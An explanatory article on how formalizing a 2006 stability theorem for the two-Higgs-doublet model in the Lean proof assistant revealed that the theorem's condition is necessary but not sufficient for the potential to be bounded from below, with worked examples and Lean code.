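# The invalid stability theorem for the two-Higgs-doublet model, found by formalizing it in Lean

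## Higgs potentials, boundedness from below and the Lean proof assistant

The two-Higgs-doublet model (2HDM) extends the Standard Model of particle physics by adding a second Higgs doublet. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (2006), by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and two colleagues at Heidelberg, gave a theorem for deciding whether the model's potential has a lower bound, and became a standard reference. In March 2026, Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath reported in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* that the theorem is false. He had found the error while rewriting the 2006 paper's argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem fails only for certain potentials on the border between having a lower bound and having none. Maniatis and colleagues have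 since added the missing condition to their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith in a footnote.

Tooby-Smith found the error without looking for it. He wanted to add some standard results on the 2HDM to Physlib, a library of physics written in Lean, and describes the project as a "tick-box exercise". He picked the 2006 paper because physicists use it as a reference, and because its mathematical style suggested that it would be easy to formalize and unlikely to contain a mistake. He knew of nothing in the literature to suggest that the theorem was wrong. He did not use AI extensively, so a human wrote and checked the definitions and statements on which the result depends.

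### The Higgs field and its potential

A Higgs doublet, usually written Φ, is a field that assigns a pair of complex numbers, or equivalently four real numbers, to every point of spacetime. The potential V gives the energy density for each constant value of the field, and in empty space the field takes a value where V is lowest. In the Standard Model that value is not zero, so the field is nonzero throughout empty space. The W and Z bosons, the quarks and the charged leptons acquire their masses by interacting with it. Three of the doublet's four real components become part of the massive W and Z bosons. The fourth appears as the Higgs boson, which experiments at CERN discovered in 2012.

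A second doublet adds four real components, all of which appear as particles. The 2HDM therefore has five Higgs bosons, three neutral and two electrically charged.

One doublet is enough to generate masses, but Maniatis and colleagues give several motives for considering two. Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that would protect the Higgs mass from very large quantum corrections, needs at least two doublets even in its simplest version. The surplus of matter over antimatter could have arisen in the early universe when the Higgs field first took on its nonzero value, but with a single doublet this works only if the Higgs boson is light. By 2006, experiments had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV, leaving only masses too high for this mechanism, and the particle found in 2012 has a mass of about 125 GeV. Maniatis and colleagues add, more loosely, that since there are three generations of quarks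 and leptons, it would not be strange if there were more than one Higgs field.

Measurements also limit what one can add. The masses of the W and Z bosons and the weak mixing angle θ, which fixes how the weak and electromagnetic forces combine, enter a ratio

ρ = (m_W / (m_Z cos θ))²

that experiments find to be very close to 1. Doublets give exactly 1 before quantum corrections, however many of them there are. Most other kinds of Higgs field that take part in giving the W and Z their masses would spoil the value unless someone tuned the parameters to restore it. Extra doublets are accordingly the simplest way to enlarge the Higgs sector, and two is the smallest number that enlarges it.

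### Why a lower bound matters

Tooby-Smith calls a potential V stable if it is bounded from below, meaning that there is a single number c such that V ≥ c for every value of the fields. This number may be very negative.

If the potential has no lower bound, then for any state of the fields, some larger field value has lower energy, so there is no state of lowest energy. That state is the vacuum, and physicists describe particles as small disturbances around it. Without a vacuum, they have nothing from which to compute masses or reaction rates. A potential that is stable in this sense can still have several separate minima, and finding the deepest is a further problem.

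All of this concerns the classical potential, before quantum corrections. Classical stability would be unnecessary if the corrections could stabilize a theory whose classical potential is unbounded from below. The physicist Kurt Symanzik long ago asked whether it is necessary, and Maniatis and colleagues cite later work that concluded it is. They give this as their reason for treating the classical question as important for the full theory.

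With one doublet the question takes a few lines of algebra. The symmetries of the Standard Model allow V to depend only on the squared length of the doublet, x = ‖Φ‖², and the requirement that the quantum theory be renormalizable rules out powers of x above the second. Up to a constant, that leaves

V = m²x + λx², with x ≥ 0.

The traditional symbol m² is misleading, because the parameter can be any real number and is negative in the Standard Model. There are three cases for λ.

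If λ is negative, the term λx² eventually outweighs the other one and V falls without limit as x grows. If λ is positive, completing the square gives

V = λ(x + m²/(2λ))² − m⁴/(4λ),

and since the square cannot be negative, V never drops below −m⁴/(4λ). If λ is zero, only m²x remains, which is a straight line starting at zero. It stays at or above zero when m² is not negative and runs off to minus infinity when m² is negative. So the potential is bounded from below exactly when λ is positive, or λ is zero and m² is not negative.

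For m² = −2, the minimum of V is −1 at x = 1 when λ = 1, −100 at x = 100 when λ = 0.01, and −10,000 at x = 10,000 when λ = 0.0001. The minimum decreases without limit as λ approaches 0, and at λ = 0 V is unbounded from below. This is not a problem for a single doublet, because λ is a fixed number and V is bounded from below for every positive λ, however small.

Two doublets make the problem much harder, partly because the potential has more parameters. In the form that Tooby-Smith uses, the part of V that is quadratic in the fields has two real coefficients and one complex one, or four real parameters. The quartic part has four real coefficients and three complex ones, or ten real parameters. The total is 14, compared with two for a single doublet. Replacing the doublets with suitable combinations of the two removes three parameters without changing the physics, but eleven remain.

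The other difficulty is that the fields can now grow in many different ways. The first doublet can grow alone, or the second, or both in any proportion and with any relative phase. Checking the obvious routes is not enough. Write x₁ and x₂ for the squared lengths of the two doublets and consider the quartic potential

V = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂.

If only one doublet grows, V rises as half the square of that doublet's x. If both grow together, with x₁ = x₂ = x, then V = −x², which has no lower bound.

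Along any route that keeps the proportions and phase fixed while the overall size increases, the potential reduces to the one-doublet form, with values of m² and λ that depend on the route. The 2006 theorem relies on the invalid inference that the potential is stable if it satisfies the one-doublet rule along every such route.

### What Lean checks

A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Formalization means writing an argument in such a language. Lean is a proof assistant, as are Rocq, Isabelle and Agda.

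Every object in Lean has a type. Writing m : ℝ, for instance, declares that m is a real number. Statements are types as well, and a proof of a statement is an object of the corresponding type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type, much as a compiler checks a computer program. Users seldom write proof objects by hand. They give commands called tactics, which apply known results or break a goal into smaller goals, and Lean displays what remains to be proved after each one. When nothing remains, the tactics have produced a complete proof object, and a core component of Lean, the kernel, checks it. The check is the same whether a person, an automated tactic or an AI system found the proof.

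As a small example, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, define a particle as a mass, a velocity, and a proof that the mass is positive, so nobody can construct a particle in Lean without supplying that proof. They then define the kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove that it is never negative. The proof replaces the kinetic energy by its formula, uses the fact that the mass is positive, and calls a tactic that works out the sign of a product from the signs of its factors. The proof would fail without the condition on the mass, because a negative mass can give a negative kinetic energy.

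The one-doublet potential shows how this catches mistakes. Someone who believed that λ ≥ 0 is enough for stability could argue on paper that V is bounded from below because its quartic term is never negative. In Lean they would have to produce the number c and prove the inequality, and they would be left with a goal that no tactic can close when λ = 0 and m² is negative. Getting stuck does not by itself refute a claim, as Krippendorf and colleagues point out, because the claim may be true and the proof merely incomplete. A refutation needs its own proof, usually by counterexample. Tooby-Smith supplied a counterexample to the 2006 theorem and had Lean check it.

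Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as written, but not that those definitions are the ones a physicist intended. If someone had mistyped the kinetic energy as ⅓mv², the proof that it is never negative would still have passed. Lean also doesn't check whether the model describes nature, which is a question for experiment. A reader who wants to trust the refutation of the 2HDM stability theorem can therefore leave the algebra to Lean, but still has to compare a few definitions, above all those of the potential and of stability, with the ones in the paper.

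### Mathlib and Physlib

Formalizing a physics paper from scratch would require first defining the real numbers, complex vector spaces and much else. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, supplies these definitions. According to Rothgang's *Growing mathlib*, work on Lean began in 2013 and on Mathlib in 2017. Krippendorf and colleagues cite a count of 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors in Mathlib as of 24 September 2026. Lean checks the proofs automatically, and human reviewers check whether each addition is general enough and fits with the rest of the library.

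Physlib aims to do the same for physics. Tooby-Smith started it as HepLean, a library for high-energy physics, and renamed it PhysLean as its scope widened. On 27 February 2026, Tooby-Smith (2026) announced in *PhysLean moving again*, a post on the Lean community's forum, that PhysLean would merge with a separate library of quantum information theory, run by Alex Meiburg, under the name Physlib. The libraries merged in March, the same month as the paper on the 2HDM. When a participant in the forum discussion asked whether two modular libraries would be better, Meiburg conceded that the two had no code in common, but argued that Mathlib had succeeded because its contributors integrate everything tightly. He had seen several small standalone physics projects duplicate one another's work or adopt incompatible definitions.

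Physlib covers topics ranging from electromagnetism to quantum field theory and string theory. It now has three parts: a carefully reviewed core, the quantum information library with its own conventions, and PhyslibAlpha, which accepts large or AI-generated contributions after a lighter review. The integration is still incomplete, and the core and the quantum library remain almost disjoint. Physlib has seven maintainers and no equivalent of the Mathlib Initiative, which pays people to review contributions to Mathlib.

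Physlib's contributors work as physicists do when they write a paper, choosing a suitable starting point and deriving results from it, rather than deriving everything from axioms for the whole of physics. If someone later derives that starting point from something more fundamental, the earlier results follow from that as well. Physical assumptions are usually written in Lean as hypotheses of a theorem, so that the theorem has the form "if this holds, then that follows". Lean also allows users to declare an assumption as a new axiom, but Krippendorf and colleagues advise against it because two axioms that contradict each other would undermine every result built on them.

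In *Physics as Code*, Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith (2026) applied this approach to research on a family of models, motivated by string theory, that unify the forces of the Standard Model in a larger symmetry called SU(5). They started from lists of the charges that the particles in such a model may carry, without formalizing string theory itself. An acceptable list must meet certain requirements, such as allowing the top quark to get its mass and excluding certain dangerous interactions. Within a bounded set of allowed charges, they proved that every acceptable list can be built from a finite set of minimal lists by controlled additions. They left questions that depend on further data, such as the cancellation of quantum anomalies, for later stages.

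For the 2HDM, Tooby-Smith started from something simpler: two vectors of two complex numbers each, which are the values of the doublets at one point of spacetime, and the formula for V with its 14 real parameters. He did not derive the potential from the rest of the theory, and stability can be studied without that derivation.

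## What the 2006 theorem claimed and how to apply it

At each point of spacetime, the two doublets consist of eight real numbers, but the potential V depends on only four combinations of them. Maniatis and colleagues rewrote V in terms of those four, then separated the overall size of the fields from their relative sizes, alignment and relative phase. These steps are correct, and Tooby-Smith has proved them in Lean. The mistake is in the next step, where they derived a condition for stability.

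### From eight numbers to four

The symmetries of the Standard Model allow V to depend on the doublets only through their inner products. These are the squared lengths ‖Φ₁‖² and ‖Φ₂‖², which are real, and the product Φ₁†Φ₂, which is complex and whose conjugate is Φ₂†Φ₁. Maniatis and colleagues arrange them in a two-by-two matrix, with the squared lengths on the diagonal and the two mixed products off it. Mathematicians call such a table of inner products a Gram matrix. Four real numbers determine it, and Tooby-Smith calls the list of them the Gram vector K:

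K₀ = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖²

K₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂)

K₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂)

K₃ = ‖Φ₁‖² − ‖Φ₂‖²

These numbers cannot take arbitrary values. K₀ is a sum of squares, so K₀ ≥ 0. The inner product of two vectors is also never larger than the product of their lengths, so |Φ₁†Φ₂|² ≤ ‖Φ₁‖²‖Φ₂‖². Four times the left-hand side is K₁² + K₂², and four times the right-hand side is K₀² − K₃². The inequality therefore becomes

K₁² + K₂² + K₃² ≤ K₀².

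Any four numbers that satisfy both inequalities are the K of some pair of doublets. The corresponding matrix has two nonnegative eigenvalues, whose square roots can be used as the lengths of two perpendicular doublets. Undoing the change of basis that made the matrix diagonal then gives a pair of doublets with the required K. Maniatis and colleagues also show that two pairs of doublets with the same K differ only by a symmetry transformation of the Standard Model, which has no effect on V. A number c is therefore a lower bound for V over all doublets exactly when it is a lower bound over all allowed K. They find it curious that the allowed region has the shape of the forward light cone in relativity, with K₀ in the place of time.

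In these variables the quadratic and quartic parts of V are

V₂ = ξ₀K₀ + ξ₁K₁ + ξ₂K₂ + ξ₃K₃

V₄ = η₀₀K₀² + 2K₀(η₁K₁ + η₂K₂ + η₃K₃) + Σ η_ab K_a K_b

where a and b run from 1 to 3 and η_ab = η_ba. The four parameters ξ and ten parameters η are simple combinations of the traditional ones. If m₁₁² and m₂₂² multiply ‖Φ₁‖² and ‖Φ₂‖², for example, then ξ₀ is half their sum and ξ₃ half their difference. If λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ multiply ½‖Φ₁‖⁴, ½‖Φ₂‖⁴ and ‖Φ₁‖²‖Φ₂‖², then

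η₀₀ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2λ₃)/8, η₃ = (λ₁ − λ₂)/8, η₃₃ = (λ₁ + λ₂ − 2λ₃)/8.

Replacing the two doublets with combinations of them rotates the three numbers (K₁, K₂, K₃) and leaves K₀ unchanged. A suitable rotation always makes the matrix η_ab diagonal, which removes three of the 14 parameters.

### The potential along a ray

K₀ measures the overall size of the fields. Dividing the other three components by it gives the direction

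k = (K₁, K₂, K₃)/K₀,

which the second inequality confines to a ball of radius 1. The coordinate k₃ compares the lengths of the doublets. It is 1 when only the first is nonzero, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when they have equal length. The other two coordinates depend on how far the doublets point the same way and on their relative phase. At k = (1, 0, 0) the doublets are equal. On the surface of the ball one doublet is a complex multiple of the other, and at the centre they are perpendicular and equally long.

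Substituting K₀k for (K₁, K₂, K₃) in the potential gives

V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k)

with

J₂(k) = ξ₀ + ξ₁k₁ + ξ₂k₂ + ξ₃k₃

J₄(k) = η₀₀ + 2(η₁k₁ + η₂k₂ + η₃k₃) + Σ η_ab k_a k_b.

The formula doesn't cover K₀ = 0, where k is undefined, but both doublets vanish there and V = 0. Field values with the same direction k form a ray, along which K₀ runs from zero to infinity. J₂ and J₄ are constant on each ray, so V has the same form as the one-doublet potential, with J₂ in place of m², J₄ in place of λ and K₀ in place of x.

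### Condition C

Applying the one-doublet rule to every ray gives what Tooby-Smith calls condition C. For every k in the ball, either

J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

This is equation 4.4 in the August 2006 preprint. (The corrected 2026 text numbers its equations differently.) Maniatis and colleagues write that the condition is "necessary and sufficient" for the theory to be "at least marginally stable". They justify this by saying that the condition is equivalent to V ≥ 0 for K₀ → ∞ "in all possible directions".

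The justification is correct for each ray separately, by the same argument as for one doublet. Condition C is therefore necessary for stability, because V falls without limit along any ray that violates it. But the justification doesn't show that C is sufficient, because stability requires a single constant c that lies below V on all rays, and it covers each ray only separately.

The claim would have been very useful if it were true, because the definition of stability involves an unknown constant c and every value of the fields. Condition C involves only the signs of two explicit functions on a ball, without c or K₀.

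### The strong, weak and marginal cases

Maniatis and colleagues divide the potentials that satisfy condition C into three kinds:

- In the strong case, J₄ is positive in every direction, so the quartic terms alone make V stable.
- In the weak case, J₄ is zero in some directions and negative in none, and J₂ is positive wherever J₄ is zero.
- In the marginal case, condition C holds, and J₄ and J₂ are both zero in at least one direction.

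In the strong and weak cases, V grows without limit along every ray. In the marginal case, V is zero along at least one entire ray. The defining equations in the 2006 text are nested, so a strong potential also satisfies the weak condition and condition C, which explains the words "at least". In Theorem 1, each potential gets the strongest label whose condition it satisfies.

Strong and weak potentials really are bounded from below, and a short argument covers both. Where J₂ is positive, V cannot be negative, because J₄ isn't negative either. The directions with J₂ ≤ 0 form a closed set, and in both cases J₄ is positive throughout it, so J₄ has a smallest value m > 0 there. If −b is the lowest value of J₂, then in all these directions

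V ≥ mK₀² − bK₀ ≥ −b²/(4m),

and the last expression does not depend on the direction. In the marginal case J₄ reaches zero inside the closed set, m is zero, and the argument yields no bound. Some marginal potentials are stable all the same. V = ‖Φ₁‖⁴ is never negative, and it is zero whenever only the second doublet is present. Others are not stable, and those are the ones for which the theorem fails.

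### Theorem 1 as a recipe

Condition C still refers to infinitely many directions, which Theorem 1 replaces with at most ten numbers. A continuous function on a closed ball reaches its lowest value at a stationary point, which is either a point inside the ball where the function is level in every direction or a point on the surface where it is level along the surface. So checking J₄ at its stationary points is enough to determine whether it is ever zero or negative.

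Choose axes on which the matrix η_ab is diagonal, with entries μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃. The stationary points then satisfy

(μ_a − u)·k_a = −η_a for a = 1, 2, 3.

Inside the ball u is zero. On the surface u is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown whose value follows from the requirement that k have length 1. Solving for k and inserting the result in J₄ produces a function of u alone:

f(u) = u + η₀₀ − η₁²/(μ₁ − u) − η₂²/(μ₂ − u) − η₃²/(μ₃ − u).

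Its derivative is

f′(u) = 1 − η₁²/(μ₁ − u)² − η₂²/(μ₂ − u)² − η₃²/(μ₃ − u)²,

which equals 1 − |k|². A solution of f′(u) = 0 therefore belongs to a stationary point on the surface, and f′(0) > 0 means that there is one inside. In both cases f(u) is the value of J₄ at that point.

When u equals μ_a, we cannot divide by μ_a − u. The equation for that component then has a solution only if η_a is zero, in which case it leaves k_a undetermined. These exceptional solutions often come in families, such as a circle of stationary points with the same J₄. The formula for f still gives this common value if we drop the terms with η_a = 0. The squared length left for the undetermined part of k is f′(μ_a), so f′(μ_a) must not be negative.

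To apply the theorem, one collects the relevant values of u in a set I:

- every u with f′(u) = 0, of which there are at most six;
- u = 0, if f′(0) > 0;
- each of μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ at which f is finite and f′ is not negative.

If f is zero for some u in I, the sign of J₂ at the corresponding stationary points matters too. A third function supplies it:

g(u) = ξ₀ − ξ₁η₁/(μ₁ − u) − ξ₂η₂/(μ₂ − u) − ξ₃η₃/(μ₃ − u).

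For an exceptional solution J₂ can vary within the family, and its lowest value is g(u) − |ξ⊥|·√f′(u), where ξ⊥ is the part of (ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃) that lies along the undetermined components of k. The theorem has three verdicts:

- (i) If f(u) > 0 for every u in I, the potential is stable in the strong sense.
- (ii) If f(u) < 0 for at least one u in I, it is unstable.
- (iii) If f is never negative on I but is zero somewhere, the lowest value of J₂ decides. The potential is stable in the weak sense if that value is positive wherever f is zero. It is unstable if the value is negative in at least one case, and marginally stable if the value is never negative but is sometimes zero.

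If a potential has no quartic part, V is K₀·J₂ and the lowest value of J₂ is ξ₀ − |ξ|, where |ξ| is the length of (ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃), so no such construction is needed. Theorem 1 classifies the potential as stable if this value is positive, marginally stable if it is zero, and unstable if it is negative.

Giraldo and Burbano (2018), in *Revised Criteria for Stability in the General Two-Higgs Doublet Model*, found a shortcut. For two stationary points p and q with different multipliers they showed that

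J₄(p) − J₄(q) = (u_p − u_q)(1 − p·q),

and the last factor is always positive. The smallest u in I therefore gives the smallest J₄, and there is no need to evaluate f anywhere else. When the parameters are letters rather than numbers, one has to consider each candidate in turn as the smallest. Giraldo and Burbano did this for a potential with seven quartic parameters and recovered the conditions for strong stability that Maniatis and colleagues had published for it.

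### Four examples

The theorem can be applied to a potential with quartic part V₄ = ‖Φ₁‖⁴ + ‖Φ₂‖⁴ and any quadratic part. In this case λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 and the other λ are zero, so η₀₀ = η₃₃ = ½ and every other η vanishes. The diagonal entries are μ = (0, 0, ½), and the functions reduce to f(u) = u + ½ and f′(u) = 1. Since f′ has no zeros, there are no regular solutions on the surface. The set I is {0, ½}, where 0 is included because f′(0) is positive and ½ is included as an eigenvalue. Since f(0) = ½ and f(½) = 1 are both positive, the potential is stable in the strong sense by verdict (i). A direct calculation confirms this, because J₄(k) = (1 + k₃²)/2 has a minimum of ½, reached when the doublets have equal length.

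Making the two terms unequal brings in the regular solutions. For V₄ = ‖Φ₁‖⁴ + 3‖Φ₂‖⁴ the parameters are η₀₀ = 1, η₃ = −½ and η₃₃ = 1, and

f(u) = u + 1 − 1/(4(1 − u)), f′(u) = 1 − 1/(4(1 − u)²).

The derivative vanishes at u = ½ and u = 3/2, where f equals 1 and 3, the values of J₄ when only the first doublet is present and when only the second is. At u = 0 the derivative is ¾, so there is also a stationary point inside the ball, at k₃ = ½, with f(0) = ¾. The eigenvalue 1 is excluded because f is infinite there. All three values are positive, and the potential is again strong. The values increase with u, as Giraldo and Burbano's formula requires.

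The earlier example ½x₁² + ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the squared lengths of the doublets, has no lower bound when x₁ and x₂ grow together. Its parameters are η₀₀ = −¼ and η₃₃ = ¾, so f(u) = u − ¼ and I = {0, ¾}. Since f(0) = −¼ is negative, verdict (ii) applies, and we don't have to guess in advance the direction in which the potential falls without limit.

For the weak case, Maniatis and colleagues use the Minimal Supersymmetric Standard Model (MSSM), the simplest supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model. Supersymmetry fixes its quartic terms in terms of g and g′, the strengths of the two electroweak forces, and

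J₄(k) = [g²(1 − k₁² − k₂²) + g′²k₃²]/8.

This is never negative, but it is zero on the equator of the ball, where k₃ = 0 and k₁² + k₂² = 1. In the recipe, f(u) = u + g²/8 and I consists of 0, −g²/8 and g′²/8. f is zero at −g²/8, an exceptional solution whose stationary points form the equator. The lowest value of J₂ on the equator is ξ₀ − √(ξ₁² + ξ₂²), and requiring it to be positive gives the known stability condition for the model. If it were zero, the recipe would give marginal stability.

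### What "marginally stable" meant

Whether Theorem 1 is false depends on what "marginally stable" means, and Maniatis and colleagues do not define the term separately. In the theorem they put the number of equation 4.4 directly after it, and they describe their result for the MSSM as a condition for stability "in the sense of (4.5)", the equation for the weak case. One could conclude that the three grades of stability are only names for three conditions on J₂ and J₄. Calling a potential marginally stable would then mean only that it satisfies condition C, and the theorem could not be wrong about it. The theorem's other verdicts would also be correct, because strong and weak potentials are stable and potentials that violate condition C are unstable.

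But if the condition were just the definition of "marginally stable", the claim would be trivially true, and Maniatis and colleagues would not need the reason they give for it. A more careful defence takes "marginally stable" to mean that V is eventually at or above zero along every ray. The claim then has content, and their reason is a valid proof of it.

Both defences separate marginal stability from having a lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2006 text. The paragraph containing equation 4.4 begins by requiring a stable potential to be bounded from below. This makes a lower bound necessary for stability but does not define stability as having one. In their conclusions, however, Maniatis and colleagues write "stable, that is bounded from below". They also say that Theorem 1 gives "a complete characterisation of the stability properties" of the general potential.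 If a marginally stable potential might or might not have a lower bound, the characterisation would leave out the borderline potentials, for which a reader most needs a theorem.

Maniatis and Nachtmann, two of the four who wrote the 2006 paper, were more explicit in *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general n-Higgs-doublet model* (2015). They write that stability of the potential "means that it is bounded from below". Two sentences later they repeat, for any number of doublets, that condition C is necessary and sufficient for a model to be at least marginally stable. *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general three-Higgs-doublet model* (2014) classifies a potential's stability as strong, weak or marginal, and otherwise calls the potential "unstable". This classification does not allow a potential to be both marginally stable and unbounded.

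Others in the field also treated the grades of stability as kinds of boundedness. *Properties of the general NHDM. II. Higgs potential and its symmetries* (2010), on models with N doublets, equates "stable" with "bounded from below" and then distinguishes strong and weak stability, but not marginal stability. Giraldo and Burbano explain stability as having a lower bound, and treat the check on J₂ as guaranteeing stability in the weak or marginal sense.

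Tooby-Smith also reads the 2006 paper as counting all three cases as "bounded from below", and on that reading the theorem is false. The paper's wording supports him. So does the response of Maniatis and colleagues, who added a condition to the theorem rather than reply that "marginal stability" was only a name and didn't imply that the potential was bounded from below.

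## Formalizing the argument in Lean and finding the step that fails

Lean rejects a statement that contains an undefined term, so Tooby-Smith had to define "stable" before he could prove anything about it. He chose the ordinary definition, that V has a lower bound. His paper follows Maniatis and colleagues step by step as far as condition C, and Lean accepts everything up to that point.

### Defining the doublets, the potential and stability

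The code starts with the fields:

```
abbrev HiggsVec := EuclideanSpace ℂ (Fin 2)

structure TwoHiggsDoublet where
  Φ1 : HiggsVec
  Φ2 : HiggsVec
```

`Fin 2` is a type with exactly two elements, 0 and 1, and `EuclideanSpace ℂ (Fin 2)` is the space of vectors with one complex number for each element. `abbrev` introduces `HiggsVec` as a short name for this space. A `structure` combines several objects into one, so an object `H` of type `TwoHiggsDoublet` contains two vectors, `H.Φ1` and `H.Φ2`. Mathlib defines `EuclideanSpace` and provides lengths and inner products for its vectors, along with proofs of their usual properties.

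A second structure, `PotentialParameters`, holds the six real and four complex parameters of V. They have their usual physics names, except that a Gothic l replaces λ, which has a special meaning in Lean. Two functions give V₂ and V₄ for any parameters P and doublets H, and `potential P H` is their sum.

Some terms in these formulas add a complex number, such as m₁₂²Φ₁†Φ₂, to its conjugate. The sum is real, but its type in Lean is still complex, so Tooby-Smith takes the real part. Doing so would hide a missing conjugate, so these terms need a close check against the printed formula. The code includes all the conjugates.

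The definition of stability is short:

```
def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

The keyword `def` introduces a definition, and P is its input. `Prop` is the type of statements, so `PotentialIsStable P` is a statement about P that may be true or false. The potential is stable if there is (∃) a real number c such that, for every (∀) pair of doublets H, c is at most V. Since c comes before H, it may depend on the parameters but not on the fields. Writing < instead of ≤ would give an equivalent definition, because one can replace c with c − 1.

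### The steps that Lean accepts

To define the Gram vector K, Tooby-Smith writes the matrix of inner products as a combination of the identity and the three Pauli matrices. These four matrices form a basis for the self-adjoint two-by-two matrices, which equal their own conjugate transpose. The Lean function that extracts the coefficients takes a matrix and a proof that it is self-adjoint, so he first had to prove that the matrix of inner products is self-adjoint, a fact that a physicist writing on paper would probably mention in passing.

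He then proved the formulas for K₀ to K₃, the two inequalities that K obeys, and the converse, that every K obeying them comes from some pair of doublets. Another lemma expresses V in terms of K, the four parameters ξ and the matrix η. Some of this work is bookkeeping. For example, to show that η is symmetric, one line of tactics splits the claim into sixteen cases, one for each entry, and simplifies each.

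The formula in terms of a size K₀ and a direction k does not cover K₀ = 0, but V is zero there, so any c ≤ 0 is a valid lower bound at that point. Lowering a valid bound keeps it valid, so Tooby-Smith can consider only c ≤ 0 and divide by K₀ everywhere else. Stability then means that some c ≤ 0 satisfies c ≤ K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k) for every k in the ball and every K₀ > 0.

From this he proved that condition C is necessary. The proof consists of two lemmas, both of which take a proof of `PotentialIsStable P` as input. The first concludes that J₄(k) ≥ 0 for every k in the ball. The second also takes a proof that J₄(k) = 0, and concludes that J₂(k) ≥ 0. Its name contains `pos`, which means "greater than zero" in Mathlib's naming convention. The name doesn't affect the proof, but it could mislead readers into thinking the lemma proves J₂(k) > 0.

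### One bound for each direction, or one for all

The other half of the claim in the 2006 text is that condition C is sufficient. By the one-doublet rule, condition C is equivalent to

∀ k ∃ c ∀ K₀ > 0: c ≤ K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k),

whereas stability is

∃ c ∀ k ∀ K₀ > 0: c ≤ K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k).

In both lines k runs over the ball of radius 1. In condition C, c comes after k, so c can differ between directions, whereas stability requires a single c for all directions. Stability therefore implies condition C, but the reverse does not follow. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

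Each direction has its own lower bound, but there are infinitely many directions, so there may be no single bound that works for all of them. Where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value of V along the ray is −J₂²/(4J₄), which is the best possible c for that ray. J₂ is bounded on the ball, so this value can fall without limit only if J₄ approaches zero.

For strong and weak potentials, J₄ stays above a positive number wherever J₂ is negative, so this can happen only in the marginal case. Whether V has a lower bound then depends on how fast J₂ and J₄ go to zero.

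Suppose a family of directions is labelled by a small positive number ε, with J₂ = −ε. If J₄ = ε², the lowest value of V along each direction is −¼. If J₄ = ε⁴, the lowest value is −1/(4ε²), which falls without limit as ε shrinks. It is −25 for ε = 0.1 and −2,500 for ε = 0.01. Condition C depends only on the signs of J₂ and J₄, which are the same in both families, so it cannot distinguish them.

The reason given in the 2006 text, that V ≥ 0 for K₀ → ∞ in all directions, has the same gap. Along a ray with negative J₂ and positive J₄, V ≥ 0 once K₀ reaches −J₂/J₄. For J₂ = −ε and J₄ = ε⁴, this threshold is 1/ε³, which is a thousand for ε = 0.1 and a million for ε = 0.01, so no single field size is large enough for all directions. If there were one, V would be stable, because V could be negative only within a closed and bounded region of field values, and a continuous function has a minimum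 on such a region.

The difference is easy to miss in English, where "V has a lower bound in every direction" can mean either statement. In Lean the two statements have different types. A proof of a statement that begins with ∃ c consists of a number and a proof that the number works, so someone trying to derive stability from condition C has to supply the number before introducing any direction k. The natural candidate, −J₂(k)²/(4J₄(k)), contains k, which has not been introduced yet, so Lean rejects it.

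Tooby-Smith reports that he found the error during the formalization and that it surprised him, but he does not describe a goal that he could not prove or how he arrived at his counterexample. He compares the two conditions by their quantifiers. Stability has an ∃ for c, followed by a ∀ over four complex numbers in terms of the doublets, or four real numbers in terms of K, while condition C has only a ∀ over three real numbers. He adds that rays alone are not always enough to decide whether a potential is stable, particularly in the marginal case, and thanks the physicist Igor Ivanov for discussions on this point.

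### How far the formal result reaches

To refute the claim that condition C is sufficient, Tooby-Smith used the potential

V = K₂ + (K₀ − K₁)²,

for which J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is never negative, and it is zero only at k = (1, 0, 0), where J₂ is zero too, so condition C holds. But at k = (cos ε, −sin ε, 0), for a small angle ε, J₂ is about −ε and J₄ only about ε⁴/4. The lowest value of V in that direction is about −1/ε², so V has no lower bound. With J₂ and J₄ in place of the longer names in the code, the final lemma is

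∃ P, ¬ PotentialIsStable P ∧ (∀ k, ‖k‖² ≤ 1 → 0 ≤ J₄(k) ∧ (J₄(k) = 0 → 0 ≤ J₂(k))).

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The 2006 text states condition C differently, as J₄ > 0, or J₄ = 0 and J₂ ≥ 0. The two versions are equivalent because both hold when J₄ is positive, both require J₂ ≥ 0 when J₄ is zero, and both fail when J₄ is negative.

The code does not include Theorem 1. Tooby-Smith considers it a direct reworking of condition C and thought that formalizing this step would add little. Lean therefore confirms that condition C does not guarantee stability, but the conclusion that Theorem 1 is false also relies on deriving the recipe with f and g from condition C, which is not formalized. One can close this small gap by applying the recipe to the counterexample. It gives f(u) = u + 1 − 1/(1 − u) and I = {0, 2}, with f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 4. The lowest value of J₂ at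 u = 0 is zero, so Theorem 1 classifies the potential as marginally stable. The conclusion that the theorem is false also relies on reading "marginally stable" as a kind of boundedness, and Lean cannot settle whether that is what the 2006 text means.

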